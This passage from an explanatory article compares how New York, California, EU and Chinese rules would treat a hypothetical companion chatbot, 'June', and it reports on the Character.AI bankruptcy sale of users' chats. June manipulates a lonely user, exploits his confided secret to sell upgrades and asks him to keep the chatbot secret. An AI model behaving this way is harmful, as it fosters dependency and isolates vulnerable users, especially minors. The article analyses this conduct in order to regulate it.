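The harm condition would probably exclude most of June's requests. Losing $20 a month is unlikely to count as significant harm, though losing a relationship and most of one's friends might. According to the Act's preamble, the harm covered by the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities can accumulate over time. A series of small steps could therefore qualify if the total harm were serious and the operator were exploiting a vulnerability the Act lists, such as Daniel's age or poverty, but not loneliness.

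On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which addresses relationships with chatbots more directly. Article 14 would require providers of companion and general conversational chatbots to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In Roeingh's example of what this could cover, a companion remembers that a child was lonely the day before, says it missed them, promises to always be there and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each message seems kind, but over months the child may start to rely on the chatbot instead of other people.

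Of the rules described here, only this one is clearly aimed at such a build-up. It would also stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, with a safety exception that New York's law lacks.

Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Micro and small companies would be exempt from monitoring, the duty most likely to reveal a slow change. This is a serious gap because a small start-up can offer a very persuasive companion. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments can still change the proposal.

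### China's rules

China's rules on humanlike chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026, when some platforms deleted companions that users had created. The draft the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered adults as well as children. It required chatbots to show a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use, offer an easy way to leave, and stop when a user asked to go. It also prohibited emotional manipulation and services that damage people's relationships.

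Regulators can change a draft before it becomes binding, so these clauses do not establish what Chinese operators must do now. As drafted, the exit rule would have barred a companion from trying to keep a user who said goodbye, and the clause on relationships might have covered June's request for secrecy. Daniel's half-hour conversations would have been too short to trigger the two-hour reminder, as they are for the American reminders.

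### Which of June's requests would break the law?

The table applies each law to Daniel as an adult and to an invented 15-year-old who receives the same five requests. The results for the broader laws are judgments about how a court might read them.

| Law | Adult | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Article 47 | None | None |
| California's SB 243 | None | None |
| State laws requiring "reasonable measures" to protect minors | None | Perhaps the extra time in week 2 and the secrecy in week 5 |
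| New York's S9051B, from 2027 | None if the operator has checked his age; otherwise the same as for a child | Week 5 in any case; the other weeks if June acts like a companion |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Perhaps week 5, if June used manipulation and significant harm was likely | The same, with a stronger case if June exploited his age |
| Proposed EU KIDS Act | None | Possibly the whole sequence |

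The week-five request to keep the chatbot secret is the easiest to ban because anyone can recognise it from one message. S9051B specifically covers encouragement to keep a chatbot secret, so it would apply whether or not the teenager had agreed to anything before.

June's earlier requests would break New York's law mainly because of how June makes them. June could not tell the teenager that it missed him, ask about his feelings unprompted or imply that they had a relationship. In the fourth week, it could not bring up his secret in order to sell him longer memory. It also could not use most of what it stored about him, so selling him that memory would make little sense.

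American laws on companion chatbots don't restrict any part of the sequence if the operator has checked that the user is an adult. General consumer law might still apply if June made a false claim to get a sale, such as that it would die unless Daniel paid.

### Enforcement so far

The clearest penalty against a companion app came under privacy law. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age checks. The fine followed the 2023 order that led Replika to remove erotic role play.

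In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in the Garcia case against Character.AI and Google over a boy's death. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages, but the judge was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. The companies agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

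State governments have since brought larger cases. Kentucky sued Character.AI, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Phillips, both states allege something close to an uncontrolled experiment on the public. Levy reports that eight states had sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Courts could take years to rule on these allegations.

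### What happens to a secret when the operator is sold

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. Hong's Fortune article, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026), reports that the sale was to include private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, along with IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged.

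Users may not have expected that their data could be sold in a bankruptcy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data based on the company's privacy policy on the day of the filing, not on what a chatbot promised. If that policy prohibits the transfer, the sale must be consistent with the policy, or the court must hear from an independent privacy ombudsman and approve the sale after a hearing.

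Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer. The company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while already looking for a buyer. The Justice Department official overseeing the case asked to see the earlier versions. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. By 18 November, Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

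A company called Smirks and Pangs made the first bid for the app, offering $10 million. The company was one day old when Character.AI selected it. The proposed contract placed no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations from the sale.

The same company won the auction with a higher bid. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the bid was worth more than $32 million in total. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, but not to the app or users' chats. The sale is not final, because the court will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

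In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that it will transfer users' characters and chat histories to the new owner so that people can continue without interruption. It will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data. The states had asked for protection for any chat that someone wrote as a minor. Excluding under-18s' accounts is a substantial concession, but it may not cover chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16, or those of a child who registered as an adult.

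The transfer benefits adult users. Before a buyer appeared, the company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable bid, and many people would then have lost their companions. But the new owner will also decide what those companions ask for. If June's operator were sold, Daniel might notice no change in June's name or manner, even though a company he had never heard of now had his secret and the record of what he had agreed to.

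A buyer could also drop safeguards that the old operator adopted voluntarily. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The Illinois Attorney General's Office warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a purchaser could reverse such limits. A ban on using confidences to sell things would therefore protect Daniel better if it were in a law, or at least in a contract that binds later owners.

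### Objections to the new rules

Critics say the new rules are too vague to follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her organisation's example is a chatbot that praises a child for confiding in it, which a court might see as harmless support or as illegal flattery. The European test has a different problem, because providers must predict before release which designs are likely to make children dependent. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

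A clear rule can avoid this vagueness but may cover too much, as the peanut example shows. The secrecy rule seems to strike a better balance, because an operator can test whether a chatbot follows it, and a chatbot rarely has a good reason to tell a child to hide their conversations.

The industry group Tech:NYC argues that New York's law raises free-speech concerns and could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools. The Florida ruling does not settle the free-speech question, since it came early in a case about one death and did not concern a ban on flattery or opinions. If a court struck down that ban in S9051B, the secrecy rule could survive, because the law keeps its other provisions in force.

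Age checks create a privacy risk for people who want to confide in a chatbot anonymously. New York requires operators to offer more than one way to verify age, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must also delete the information they collect immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions. These safeguards reduce the risk but depend on companies following them. An adult who refuses to be checked will get the restricted chatbot.

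The restrictions could also take company away from lonely people. Brinsa describes how New York's 2025 law used unprompted emotional questions to define AI companions, while the 2026 law lists such questions as unsafe for minors. A teenager in New York may therefore be able to use a chatbot for information but not for friendship. The trial with first-year students gives some reason to think the average loss would be small. But those students had many other people around them at university, and a teenager with nobody else to talk to might miss the chatbot much more.
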